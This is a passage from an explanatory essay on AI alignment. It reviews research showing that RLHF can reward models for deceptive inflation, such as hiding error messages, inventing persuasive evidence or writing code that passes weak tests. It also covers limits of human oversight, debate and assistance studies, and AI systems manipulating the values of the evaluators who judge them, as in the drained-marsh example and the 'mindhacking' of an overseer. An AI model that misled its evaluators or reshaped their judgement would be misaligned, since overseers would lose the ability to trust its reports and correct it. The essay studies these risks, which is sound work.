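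She could avoid this problem by being more suspicious. If she thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time, showing errors would look better than hiding them. But suspicion can lead to overjustification. Suppose another program always installs successfully and leaves no message. A quiet installation is worth 10, one with a long, tedious log is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or that the system did nothing, it looks worth only 5 to her. RLHF will then favour the tedious log, although the quiet installation is better. If she becomes very trusting instead, a silent log will look better than a tedious one, but the system can also get a silent log by doing nothing. In Lang and colleagues' version, where attempts can fail and leave an error message, a simulated agent with a trusting evaluator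 learned to skip the installation.

Their main theorem generalises these examples. It assumes that a given sequence of events always produces the same observations. If no policy both looks best and is truly best, then the policy that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

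Developers could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for a simulated evaluator's beliefs. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy and the corrected version found it three times, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction requires developers to know what the evaluator would believe on seeing any possible log. Even that may not be enough, because if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system had switched off error messages, developers cannot tell from the evaluator's ratings whether she values the two cases differently.

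The theorem does not establish how often real evaluators face this problem or how much harm it does. In some ways the imaginary evaluator is better than real ones, because she makes fairly consistent choices based on her beliefs. The model also leaves out systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing.

### An influential experiment and its flaws

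Wen and colleagues tested the idea on people, using language models that were small by 2024 standards. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for judging correctly.

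Wen and colleagues compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained the reading model once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots and once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on this kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually relied on a few simple tests.

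| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there isn't due to a different mix of right and wrong answers. The evaluators hadn't become lazy either, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training.

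The evaluators' comments suggest how the models misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing after training. In one case it included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while an earlier program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

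For a time this looked like direct evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) then tried to build on the work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer and got no extra reward for finding it, so it could learn to do little except produce plausible arguments.

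Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the missing text and used a newer language model that reasoned step by step. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%. To separate the effects of these changes, they cut the text again but kept the newer model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full text therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but the cuts do not entirely explain why the original model behaved as it did.

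Their replication covers only one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators. They found smaller problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun it. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many developers cut texts this way. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

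That reply makes the experiment more relevant to Lang and colleagues' theory and less relevant to ordinary RLHF. The experiment supports the claim that a model learns to sound right when neither it nor its evaluator can easily find out what is right. According to the replication, a model with the relevant information can often get a higher reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

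### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Too little information is only one reason why people judge badly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, identify five bottlenecks in human supervision:

1. **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** A mediocre answer may look good beside a terrible one.
2. **Plural and contested values.** Raters may know all the same facts and still disagree about whether an answer is too blunt.
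3. **Limited attention and throughput.** Nobody can read everything that a thousand agents do in a day.
4. **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** To judge whether advice was good, someone may have to imagine what would have happened without it.
5. **Expertise-limited verification.** Someone who knows no engineering can't check the design of a bridge, however long they look at it.

Psychologists have long studied the first of these. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention that irrelevant alternatives can change which option people prefer and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. They point out that researchers have rarely applied these findings to ratings of open-ended text.

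The bottlenecks need different remedies. Wen and colleagues' reading task is mainly an example of the third, because people without a time limit had established the correct answers. More time would probably have helped their evaluators a great deal, but it would do much less for someone checking a proof in a branch of mathematics she had never studied.

### Can AI systems help people judge?

Defenders of human judgement reply that people can get help evaluating difficult outputs. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, often with help from other AI systems. In a debate, for example, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a false argument will be easier to recognise once an able opponent has attacked it.

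Debate usually helps judges more than a single adviser who may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on the single-adviser arrangement, called consultancy, in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out.

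Debate may still do no better than simpler methods. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early experiments on reading comprehension often found no advantage over them. It proposes that the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to smaller points that a weak judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

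*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some of the best recent evidence in favour of debate. The researchers recorded judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what people already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%, a large gain, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, which limits the value of debate for training, where a model often does the scoring instead of a person.

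It is also unclear whether debate would keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but success in every game fell as the overseen system became stronger.

Another approach is to have a model criticise an output before a person judges it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. It helped individual people find more mistakes, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

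Shi and colleagues ran a much larger study of other kinds of help. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions of fact, plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. For each item, they took the most common answer among three people. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3%. People and Sonnet often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%.

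The researchers then tried two ways of helping people. The first showed them three possible answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each. The second used another model, Gemini, to divide the task into parts, fill in those it was confident about and leave the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second, because people did better where the AI was right but became much worse at correcting its mistakes. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet had got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini had got wrong.

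This is a serious problem for oversight, since a supervisor is most useful when the system has made a mistake. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second. Even the best automatic methods for deciding whether to trust the person or the AI were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than simply using whichever of the two was better overall.

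Shi and colleagues tested only some kinds of AI assistance, and did not include debate or critiques. They collected the assisted and unassisted judgements separately and could not show that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. Their second method was also a weak test of dividing up a task. On one large dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

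Dividing a task into smaller questions can remove the thing people are supposed to judge, even when they do more of the work. Shi and colleagues report that an earlier study by Xu and colleagues found this method useful for factual questions and reading comprehension but useless for detecting deception. The smaller questions were about what a conversation said, not whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously.

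Some tasks may remain hard however people divide them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors. If AI systems did this research, the results could contain unnoticed mistakes even if no system was trying to sabotage the work. Checking each result separately might not help, because Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents that share weights and training data to make related mistakes. Many apparently independent results could then support the same false conclusion that a system was safe.

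How well assistance improves people's judgement depends heavily on what it shows them. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Seeing a verdict may encourage people to copy it instead of judging the evidence themselves. The evidence so far indicates that some procedures improve some judgements, but nobody has shown that any of them would let people reliably evaluate systems far more capable than themselves.

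### Is the definition at fault, or the measurement?

These problems would refute a definition of "aligned" as "approved by the evaluator at the time", because the system that hides its error messages would count as better aligned than the honest one. The first section includes no such definition, but developers can easily start to treat it as true. Wen and colleagues observe that many researchers use human evaluation as the final measure of whether their methods work.

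If Hubinger's phrase "would judge" refers to people who have the relevant information, an evaluator who approves an output with a hidden failure is wrong about whether the system is impact aligned. Her mistake is no reason to change the definition of impact alignment, just as a tumour that no scan has found is no reason to change the definition of a tumour.

Lang and colleagues' argument depends on such a standard. They can say that the evaluator overestimates a policy only because they compare its apparent value with its true value by her own standard. They also consider an unrealistic evaluator who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. Her average estimate of its value would be correct even if she saw no logs. The ordinary evaluator's standard is therefore sound, and she is misled by her false beliefs.

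Christiano's definition is even less vulnerable to this objection, because it depends on what a system is trying to do rather than on how well evaluators can judge its outputs. Evaluators' ignorance makes a bad motive harder to detect, and may make one more likely if Cotra is right about the incentives in training. That would be a good reason to stop relying on their ratings, but not a reason to want something other than a system that tries to help people.

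The objection is thus mainly about measurement. It is still serious, because a developer who can't tell whether a system meets a definition can't use that definition to decide whether to release the system. In some cases the definition itself also becomes less clear. It is easy to say what the evaluator would think of a hidden error message, because she would understand it as soon as someone showed it to her. With a fuzzy task, experts might see all the evidence and still disagree. With a scientific plan that no living person can follow, an informed judge would need years of education or abilities that nobody has. She might then care about different things, and it would no longer be obvious that the original evaluator would have reached the same verdict.

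## What if the AI changes the judgement it is measured by?

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator's values never change, so an onlooker who knows the facts can say exactly where her ratings go wrong. This is much harder if using the system changes her values. Her rating may then accurately reflect her opinion, even though she holds that opinion only because of the system she is rating.

Catalin Mitelut, Benjamin Smith and Peter Vamplew focus on this problem in a 2023 preprint and in *Position*, their 2024 conference paper. They argue that systems aligned only with human intent will gradually take away people's agency, roughly a person's continuing ability to choose among worthwhile goals and achieve them. Unlike Cotra's Alex, these systems need not seek power, and *Position* extends the argument to systems that always tell the truth.

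### Two diagrams and a formula

Mitelut and colleagues draw two causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. The first represents the usual approach to AI safety. Developers try to match the AI's goals to human intent and prevent deliberate misuse, and people then evaluate the results. No arrow leads into human evaluation, as if people's intentions and goals had no outside causes. In the second diagram, society, biology and the AI itself all influence how people evaluate. Since evaluation also affects what the AI does, the arrows form a loop.

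Few alignment researchers would defend the first diagram as a description of human beings. Wei Dai was already worried about manipulation when he discussed Christiano's definition in 2018. But the diagram fairly describes what many training methods assume. RLHF, for example, treats people's choices between answers as evidence of preferences they had before the model existed.

The loop in the second diagram shows that people's evaluation of an AI system may not be an independent check on it. Whether that is bad depends on what kind of influence the system has. A good piano teacher changes how her pupils hear music, and they later judge her lessons by standards they learned from her, but this isn't harmful in itself.

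The same assumption appears in the formula that Mitelut and colleagues give for an intent-aligned system. They describe it as a system that maximises expected value over a set of possible actions, given what people intend:

chosen action = argmaxᵢ E_AI( H_evaluation(*a*ᵢ), *I* )

Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the actions open to the system, and *I* is the human's intent. H_evaluation(*a*ᵢ) is the human's evaluation of action *a*ᵢ. E_AI is the average of that evaluation under the system's own model of the person and the world, and argmaxᵢ selects the action with the highest average.

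Suppose a woman asks an AI system to plan her evenings so that she can revive her Italian. It could book an Italian class, which she would rate 7 out of 10, or put on an Italian crime series with subtitles, which she would rate 5 by her present standard. But the system predicts that after a few episodes she will care more about the plot than about speaking Italian, and will rate the evening 9. The formula selects the crime series because H_evaluation doesn't specify when her judgement should be taken, so the system doesn't have to use the standard she had when she made the request.

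### Three steps towards a loss of agency

Mitelut and colleagues argue that a system following the formula avoids a harmful action only if it expects people to evaluate that action badly, which leaves the evaluators responsible for keeping the system safe. They conclude that keeping humans "in the loop" will protect people less and less as systems become better at influencing them.

This holds for anyone whose only safeguard is her own opinion. But the teacher might have a daughter who asks what happened to the Italian class. Someone who has never used the system, a regulator or a rival company can also still judge it by the old standard. They provide less protection as the system reaches more people. If the daughter gets her ideas about a good evening from the same system, she may see nothing wrong.

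A loss of agency then goes unmeasured, because the teacher rates one evening at a time and each evening is pleasant. She may miss out on meeting people in the class and lose the confidence to join another, but she would not give any single evening a low rating for that reason.

One objection is that a system that learned what people value would learn that they value being able to choose, and would take care to leave them good alternatives. Mitelut and colleagues accept that a system might, at best, include agency in its model of human values. But they worry that it would give agency no special priority, and so could keep giving up a little of it for a little more of something else. They also think that human values are very flexible, and that biology sets no firm limit on how much control people can learn to live without. They therefore want systems to assess agency separately from everything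 else people want.

This answer is persuasive about a system that gives agency too little weight or lets that weight fall, but less so about one that weighs agency as the teacher would. People regularly give up some freedom for other things, as when they have children or sign a mortgage, and they are often right to.

The third step is that the system can benefit from the loss, because predictable people are easier to satisfy. If the teacher might want any of four kinds of evening, each equally often, and the system has to prepare one without knowing which, it will be right 25% of the time. If she comes to want television on 97 evenings out of 100, it can be right 97% of the time. A system that compared these two futures by how often she got what she wanted would rank the second higher. Mitelut and colleagues argue more generally that goals that are easy to satisfy will crowd out the others,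 leaving people with fewer options.

A drawing of a mouse in a small grid illustrates the result. At first the grid contains basic food, better food, company, danger and something unknown. An AI that optimises the mouse's rewards removes the danger, but it also removes other squares until little remains except what the mouse needs to survive. The drawing leaves out a step in the argument. A mouse that still wanted company would presumably rate the smaller grid badly, so the AI would have to change what the mouse wanted before the formula would favour removing that square.

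The third step also needs an assumption about time that is missing from the formula, which evaluates a single action. If the system chooses each evening's activity only to get a good rating that evening, it gains nothing by making the teacher easier to please next year. It could still narrow her tastes by accident, but it would have a reason to do so only if it, or the process that trained it, took account of ratings over a long period.

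### Four actions and a small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations to show how people could lose options without any misunderstanding or power-seeking. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions, each of which has some probability of producing a reward. The values of the actions drift at random, but all four are equally good in the long run, so no way of choosing is better than another. The person learns by a method called temporal-difference learning, which in its simplest form works like this after each choice:

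new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

where α sets how quickly the person learns. An action that has recently paid well therefore looks better, and the person chooses it more often.

The researchers then added an AI that knows the person's values perfectly. At each step, the AI works out which action is best for the person, suggests it and slightly raises the value the person places on it. In one version, this influence was 1/200 as large as the random fluctuations. Even so, over 10,000 steps the person increasingly chose a single action, and all of the reward came from it. When the researchers averaged 100 runs, most of the reward still came from one action. The total reward was much larger than without the AI.

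An influence 1/200 the size of a random change can build up over many steps if it always favours the same action. Random changes largely cancel out if they are independent of one another, so after 10,000 steps their typical combined effect is only as large as √10,000 = 100 of them. The AI's nudges would add up to 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50, half the typical random drift, and would always help the action that was already ahead. The simulation gives good reason not to dismiss a steady influence just because each instance of it is tiny.

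The simulation shows much less about whether an intent-aligned system would exert such an influence, because the researchers built the influence in. The simulated AI raised the value of the best action by design. It did not discover that it could change the person's values or that it would benefit from doing so. The researchers also left out most of what might limit the effect. The simulated person never gets bored, has no friends with different tastes and does not care about keeping alternatives open.

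It is also unclear whether the simulated person has lost anything. As described, the other three actions remain available, but the person stops choosing them and receives more reward than before. Someone who finds a café she loves and goes there every day has narrowed her choices in the same sense. Calling this a loss assumes either that a wide range of wants is valuable in itself, or that the person will later need the neglected options and be unable to use them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test either.

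Other researchers had proposed that recommender systems could avoid polarising people by keeping to a person's original values instead of constantly updating. Mitelut and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they fixed the AI's knowledge of the person at the start, and got similar results. So an AI may narrow someone's choices even while serving her original values, if it keeps pushing her towards whatever was best by those values.

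### Feeling in control

The teacher would probably notice if someone locked her in the house, but she might not notice that her interests had narrowed. Mitelut and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between feeling like an agent and actually causing what happens. Psychologists and neuroscientists call the feeling a sense of agency. Someone can have it while knowing little about where her goals came from.

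Mitelut and colleagues suggest that evolution gave people this feeling as a stand-in for real control. It worked well enough because, for most of human history, what people intended was closely related to what was good for them. They expect that connection to break down when people deal with AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The teacher could then feel as free as ever, and sincerely say so, while losing influence over her own life.

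They also cite research on predicting decisions from brain activity, including some evidence that researchers can detect a choice before the person is aware of making it. In the best-known experiments, from the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it. A characteristic brain signal began to build about a third of a second before the time they reported deciding. Later researchers used brain scans to predict, several seconds in advance, which of two buttons people would press.

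Neuroscientists still disagree about what these results mean. The predictions from brain scans were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Aaron Schurger and others have argued that Libet's signal may largely reflect random fluctuations in brain activity that trigger a movement when a person has no reason to choose one moment over another. In that case, the signal would not show that the brain had already decided. The choices were also trivial, such as when to twitch a finger, and predicting them is very different from predicting whether someone will leave her husband.

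Mitelut and colleagues expect neural recording to improve quickly. The number of single neurons that researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years from the 1950s to the 2010s, and had since reached a million in mice, sampled about twice a second. Mitelut and colleagues think major advances in decoding human actions would require recording 1% of the neurons in the human cortex, or much less, and that this could be possible within years. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so 1% would be 160 million, or 160 times the mouse record. The forecast therefore depends heavily on much less than 1% being enough.

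The main argument depends only on the more modest claim that people often fail to notice what has shaped their preferences. The distinction between feeling in control and being in control already allows for this. It doesn't matter whether the teacher's brain settled on the crime series before she was aware of it. A system can learn a great deal about her from what she watches and when she switches it off, without recording her brain activity.

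Prediction alone does not take away control. Its effect depends on how the predictor uses the knowledge. Mitelut and colleagues think that an agent loses power when someone else can predict what it will do. That is true in poker, but an honest shopkeeper gains from being predictable because people trust her with their money, and a friend who knows that you would refuse a bribe has not made you less free.

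### Passing the test by changing the judges

Impact alignment depends on what "we would judge" to be bad, but a system that can change people's values may be able to choose the values they judge it by.

Suppose an AI system manages a valley's water supply and can meet its targets most cheaply by draining a marsh that the residents love. The system also writes the local news summaries that most of them read, and answers their children's questions about nature. Over two years, it plays on the residents' fears and never mentions the marsh's birds, until most of them think of the marsh as an eyesore and are pleased when the system drains it.

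| Judges | Draining the marsh | Two years of slanted news |
|---|---|---|
| The residents as they were | Bad | Bad |
| The residents as they have become | Good | Harmless, or even helpful |

The system is impact aligned by the later residents' standard because it influenced them. The second column of verdicts makes the problem worse, because people whose minds the system has changed may approve of the manipulation as well as its result.

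A defender of Hubinger's definition can say that "we" means people as they were before the system influenced them. The system then fails the test, as it should. But suppose it had instead told the residents, truthfully, that mosquitoes from the marsh were spreading a dangerous disease. Their earlier opinion would then be the worse guide, because they formed it without knowing about the disease. A definition that always relied on people's earlier judgement would leave out everything they learn from an AI system, including what is true and important.

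The definition would therefore need to distinguish teaching people from manipulating them. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about how to define it exactly. Hubinger's short phrase does not make this distinction, so impact alignment is vague in such cases and, if the later judges are the ones who count, also incomplete.

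The flaw matters most for slow changes that people might come to welcome, such as handing more and more decisions to a system that decides well.

### Seeking approval and trying to help

Christiano's definition has a much better defence. Suppose the assistant in his example, which goes to the shop for H, knows H wants oranges but finds only apples, and spends the afternoon changing H's mind until H is delighted with apples. H then gives the errand the highest rating. The assistant has done very well by Mitelut and colleagues' formula, but it has failed by Christiano's definition because it was trying to get H to approve of what it had done rather than trying to do what H wanted.

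The formula therefore describes a system that seeks approval. Such a system may behave exactly like a helpful one as long as helping is the easiest way to earn approval. When changing the person is easier, the two systems behave differently, and Christiano's definition counts only the helpful one as aligned. Most people also don't want to be manipulated, so an assistant that manipulated H would be acting against another of H's wishes.

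The defence depends on when H's wants are assessed. If "what H wants" meant whatever H will want by the time the fruit arrives, an assistant that changed H's taste could claim to have been trying to do what H wants. Christiano doesn't specify a time, but he explained his definition by comparing a system to a human assistant, and few people would say that a human assistant who changed H's taste in this way was trying to help.

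Some years before he published the definition, Christiano had considered a design much closer to the formula. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this behaviour approval-directed. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes a version that maximises how far the operator would consider an action good "upon reflection". Christiano argued that even such a system need not have an incentive to tamper with its judge.

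His argument depends on exactly what the agent compares. When a critic asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument that would "mindhack" him into approving, Christiano answered with a choice between two actions, leaving Hugh alone and hacking him. With invented numbers, the ratings might be:

| | Rating for leaving Hugh alone | Rating for hacking Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| From Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0.1 |
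| From Hugh once hacked | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A system that only maximizes its rating will hack Hugh, because it will receive 1.0 if it hacks him and 0.8 if it leaves him alone. Arthur instead first estimates how likely Hugh is to be in a hacked state, and uses that same estimate to assess both actions. If he puts the probability at 10%, leaving Hugh alone has an expected rating of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and hacking him has an expected rating of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19, so Arthur leaves him alone.

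But if Arthur puts the probability above about 47%, hacking has the higher expected rating. Whether Hugh is hacked depends on what Arthur does, so expecting to hack Hugh gives Arthur a reason to do it. Christiano conceded that such a belief could be self-fulfilling, and he relied more on other protections. One was to give the agent only a small set of actions, so that a single step could not contain a whole plan for taking control. The other was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not take place. Only the first row of the table would then count, so hacking Hugh could never get the higher rating.

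Tampering may not require contact with a real person. Another critic imagined an agent that tests every possible plan on a simulated Hugh. If it searches enough plans, it may find one whose description brainwashes the simulation into approving. Christiano pointed out that the danger lies in describing the plan to Hugh, and that carrying it out would not brainwash anyone. The real Hugh would keep his values, but his agent's choices would no longer reflect them, which is closer to ordinary reward hacking.

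Mitelut and colleagues can reply that developers train on ratings, whatever definition they started with. Leike and colleagues, for example, aimed to satisfy the user's intentions but proposed to do so with a learned reward model. The formula describes that goal poorly, but it describes the method much better. It is therefore a serious warning about what people may build while aiming at intent alignment. It fails as an objection to the definition, because a developer who built an AI that seeks approval would not have achieved intent alignment.

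### Influence that the defence doesn't cover

The defence protects only the operator. Many deployed systems act for a company while they talk to its customers. If the company wants people to spend more hours with its chatbot, and the chatbot makes them lonelier and more dependent to keep them talking, it is trying to do what its operator wants. The users may be content and rate it highly. The chatbot meets Christiano's definition of alignment unless the company would object to its methods.

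The defence also doesn't cover influence that nobody intends. The teacher's system may sincerely try to help her learn Italian. It notices that she enjoys the evenings when she watches television, suggests more of them and reasonably takes her growing enthusiasm as evidence of what she wants. It never tries to change her. Under Christiano's definition, read *de dicto*, this system is aligned but mistaken, like the assistant who buys apples in good faith.

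The assistant learns of his mistake when H opens the bag, but the teacher's feedback doesn't reveal her system's mistake. Her ratings keep rising, and if the system asks whether she is happy with her evenings, she will truthfully say that she is. A well-motivated system would have to suspect that it had influenced her, and then work out what she would have wanted without that influence. Christiano's definition treats the ability to do this as a matter of competence.

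Other people and systems can also change what an operator wants before she instructs her own AI system. Personalised advertising might persuade the teacher to put her savings into a worthless scheme. She asks her system to make the transfer, and it does so with good motives, perhaps after warning her. Advertisers, churches and governments were trying to shape what people want long before AI. But an assistant that treats its operator's present wishes as final gives her no protection against such influence, and it may carry out the resulting mistakes faster than she could herself.

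These cases show that intent alignment is incomplete even when the system has a good motive. A supporter of the definition can accept this and still say that a well-meaning system is the best starting point. If the teacher tells such a system that she is worried about becoming too dependent on it, it will try to help. A system that seeks her approval might instead try to make her stop worrying, since that could be easier than making her less dependent.

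### From possible influence to inevitable loss

Mitelut and colleagues go well beyond the claim that a system could change people's judgement without violating the definitions. In the preprint, they argue that AI systems are "guaranteed" to optimise for less human agency. In the abstract of *Position*, they say only that preserving agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for", but in the introduction they still claim that intent-aligned systems converge, by design, on strategies that reduce agency.

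A single possible case is enough to show that a definition is incomplete. To show that pursuing the definition is harmful, one needs some reason to expect such cases to be common. For systems to converge on a loss of agency, several things would have to be true together:

1. What a system does affects how people will evaluate it later.
2. These effects keep pushing in the same direction, for example because training rewards good ratings over a long period.
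3. That direction reduces agency, because people with less of it give better ratings.
4. Nothing pushes back strongly enough, whether it is boredom, regret, other people, competing systems or the law.

The diagrams reasonably support the first condition. In the simulation, the second holds because the researchers programmed the AI to keep reinforcing whichever action was best, and the fourth holds because the simulated world contains no opposing forces. The simulation supports the third only for a person who doesn't mind having one choice left.

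*Position* uses Goodhart's law to support the claim of convergence. The law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Mitelut and colleagues reason that as AI systems take on more complex problems, the solution that scores best on the measure will be one in which humans have less control. Goodhart's law gives a reason to worry about anything people care about that the measure leaves out. But it doesn't determine whether that thing will decline, improve or stay the same, which depends on how it is related to the measure.

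Sometimes an AI system can get better ratings by changing people in ways that benefit them. A physiotherapist's patients are usually most grateful when they no longer need her. If people rated an AI system on whether they could walk again, or pass an examination without help, it would get its best ratings by making them more capable. The teacher rated her evenings on how much she had enjoyed them. If she had instead rated the system once a year, after a conversation with an Italian, it would have had good reason to book the class.

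## Which preferences should count when an AI can change them?

A system that tries to earn good ratings from someone whose tastes it can change needs a rule for which ratings to count. It could count the ratings she gives now, the ones she will give later, or the ones she would have given if the system had left her alone. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed this choice mathematically and compared eight rules. They found that each can either encourage a system to influence people in ways they don't want or stop it from doing much.

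### A decision process with changing rewards

Researchers usually model an AI system's decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores each step, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average. For a news service, the state might include the day's events, the action would be the report it publishes, and the reward would be the reader's rating.

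In this model *R* never changes, so the model can't represent a reader who comes to like a different kind of report. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else about her that affects her ratings. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's action affects the next θ as well as the next state. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

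A person in one cognitive state can have opinions about what happens to her in another, as when someone sober decides what her friends should do if she gets drunk. The model therefore includes several evaluations of each action. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, disagreement between these evaluations doesn't affect which policy to choose. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

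Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't settle which preferences should count. The natural reading is that each step gets the rating of the person as she is at that step, but this is only one possible rule, and it has serious faults. They also prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any rule for scoring whole histories, so using one doesn't determine which rule to choose.

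In practice, *R*_θ would be whatever the best available method could learn from the person's feedback at the time. Existing methods cannot cleanly separate her values from her beliefs, or from temporary states such as hunger. Some apparent changes of preference would therefore be changes of belief, as with Lang and colleagues' evaluator, whose values stay the same while her information varies.

### Five rounds of reports

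As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a news service sends a reader five reports, each of which can be careful or angry. She rates careful reports 6 and angry ones 4. After one angry report her tastes change for good, and from then on she rates careful reports 3 and angry ones 9.

| Ratings that count | Five careful reports | Five angry reports | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original ratings | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Careful |
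| The ratings she holds at each moment | 5 × 6 = 30 | 4 + (4 × 9) = 40 | Angry |
| Her final ratings | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 9 = 45 | Angry |

The service knows everything about her and makes no mistakes, and the facts are the same in every row. Only the standard for judging the reports differs, and it determines the verdict. The situation is normatively ambiguous because careful reports are best by her original ratings, while angry ones are best by the ratings she could come to have.

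The second row also depends on the original reader and the changed one using the same scale, because it adds a 4 from the first to 9s from the second. If anger only makes her give more extreme scores, the total of 40 may not represent more satisfaction than the total of 30.

### Eight rules and how they fail

The table below applies all eight of Carroll and colleagues' rules to the news service, assuming her tastes would have stayed the same without it.

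| Rule | Ratings that count | What the service sends |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment | Angry reports |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Angry reports |
| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | Careful reports |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held at each moment without the system | Careful reports |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Careful reports |
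| Myopic reward | Her present rating of the next report only | Careful reports |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have | Depends on what she would get otherwise |

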